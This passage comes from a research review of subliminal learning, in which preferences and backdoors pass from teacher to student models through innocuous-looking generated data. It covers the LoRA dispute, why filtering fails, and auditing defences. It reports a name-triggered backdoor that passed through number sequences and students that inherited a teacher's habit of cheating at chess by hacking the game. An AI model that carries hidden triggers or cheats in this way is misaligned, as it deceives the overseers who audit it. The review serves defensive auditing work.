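The theoretical argument applies to any kind of output, including pixel values and sound samples. If the effect exists for pictures, it is most likely to appear when one fine-tuned copy of a generator makes training pictures for another copy. The argument does not apply when a classifier trains on generated pictures, because the classifier starts from different parameters and learns to produce labels instead of pixels.

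Labels and captions are a more immediate concern. Developers often have a model write captions for their images or video, as Kandinsky Lab does. If the captioning model and the new model come from the same base, the setup resembles the shape-counting experiment, even when every picture is a real photograph.

Language models can pass on backdoors as well as preferences in this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names.

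The student learned a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word. When it trained on the finished text alone, it learned only the format of the answers. Buyers of finished files normally don't get these probabilities, which may limit what the files can pass on.

### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

For most of these students, training changed only the small set of weights that LoRA adds. Hatami and colleagues, for instance, trained about 0.4% of the weights in their 3-billion-parameter vision-language students. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in their paper's title that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

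The effect first grew and then shrank as LoRA's rank, which sets how many weights it adds, increased. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three language models.

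There is also evidence on the other side. The digit experiment doesn't use LoRA. Amjith and colleagues fully fine-tuned two cat students, and on one prompt the share of cat pictures rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for LoRA students trained on the same samples. Their LoRA students became only slightly less likely to name the trait as the rank rose from 8 to 256.

Calling the effect an artifact therefore seems too strong, though the counterexample from a large model rests on two students, one animal and one prompt. The fully fine-tuned cat students also used a different model from the students in the negative results and ten times as much training data, and either difference could matter. The dispute changes little for an auditor, because LoRA is a common and cheap way to fine-tune. Full fine-tuning may reduce the risk but is not a dependable defence.

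### Why checking single examples may find nothing

A filter had removed every wrong answer from the shape-counting data, but the remaining examples still passed on the trait. The two teachers often wrote the same numbers. In one run with lions as the target, they agreed at 68.6% of positions.

Even where the two datasets differed, the frequency of a single number gave only about 0.005 bits of information about which teacher had written it, and identifying the teacher would take a full bit. These small amounts of information can add up over the 64,000 numbers in the dataset. An auditor with both datasets could probably show that they differ, but an auditor with only one has no standard for how often a number such as 47 should occur. Even proof that the datasets differ would not reveal that the trait involved lions.

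Removing the most suspicious examples is also unlikely to help, because the signal is spread across the whole dataset. In the panda experiment, 512 examples were enough to produce a gap of about three points, so discarding a tenth of the 8,000 examples would probably change little.

Altering every example may work better. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers within each answer, or paraphrasing text, destroyed the signal. Shuffling would leave every answer in the shape-counting task correct, although nobody appears to have tried it there. Shuffling an image's pixels, however, would ruin the picture. A model without the trait should do any paraphrasing, because Blank and colleagues found that a biased teacher's paraphrases can also carry the trait.

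### Changing the base model

The simplest precaution is to train the student from a different base model than the teacher's. In the digit experiment, the student's accuracy fell to chance when its initial weights differed from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues also found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Blank and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They found that a teacher model's preference acts much like a fixed shift added to its internal representations. The shift makes the model favour owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. The link between these two effects is specific to that model, so training a different model on the same numbers should not make it favour owls.

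Choosing a different base model from the teacher's requires knowing which model produced the data, and models with different names can share a base. In one test, two models from the OLMo family could each pick up traces of a preference from numbers the other had generated, so a close relative of the teacher may not be different enough. Changing the base also doesn't stop ordinary triggers or inherited visual style, which can pass between unrelated models.

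### Comparing with a control student

If the base model has to stay the same, the auditor can train two students in exactly the same way, one on the suspect data and the other, the control, on a clean teacher's answers to the same prompts or pictures. If the base model is public, it can serve as the clean teacher.

Li and colleagues trained a student model on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for the control student and 3.1% for the untrained base model. The control result shows that training on numbers does not by itself create a preference for cats.

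Comparing a student model only with the base model can mislead, because any fine-tuning may change behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether students would cheat at a chess game that they could win only by hacking it. The base model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games, students of neutral or randomly altered teachers in at most 7.3%, and students of a cheating teacher in 58.3%. Comparing only with the base model would have slightly understated the effect here. For small effects, the auditor should train several students of each kind, since two runs on equally clean data can also differ.

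### Testing the student after training

The comparison can detect a trait only if the questions bring it out. The student that answered in French would pass any test without female names. The system prompt also matters. Nief and colleagues found that one student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The auditor should test with both the training prompt and the one planned for use.

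The tests should also cover related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city and measured how much more likely each of 30 possible answers became in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald" in the student.

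An auditor who doesn't know what to ask the student can examine its weights instead. Amjith and colleagues built a "weight lens" that scores each word by how strongly the LoRA weights push the model's representations towards that word. It doesn't need the training data or any answers from the student. For 30 students that had learned to favour an animal or a colour, the lens always ranked the name of that animal or colour among the top ten of 12,688 English words, and ranked it first for 24 of the students. It found the colours even though they had not appeared in the generated pictures.

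The lens ranks some word first even for a student without a trait, so the researchers compared the scores with those of ten control students. This separated students with and without a trait almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 99.8%. The lens did worse when the teacher's trait was hatred of a subject. The top words were negative, such as "coward", and the subject was never in the top ten. Nobody has reported using the lens on a hidden backdoor, which might not correspond to any single word.

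*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another method and reports that it can identify and prevent the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. The paper also reports the effect in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks, each with an animal preference as the hidden trait.
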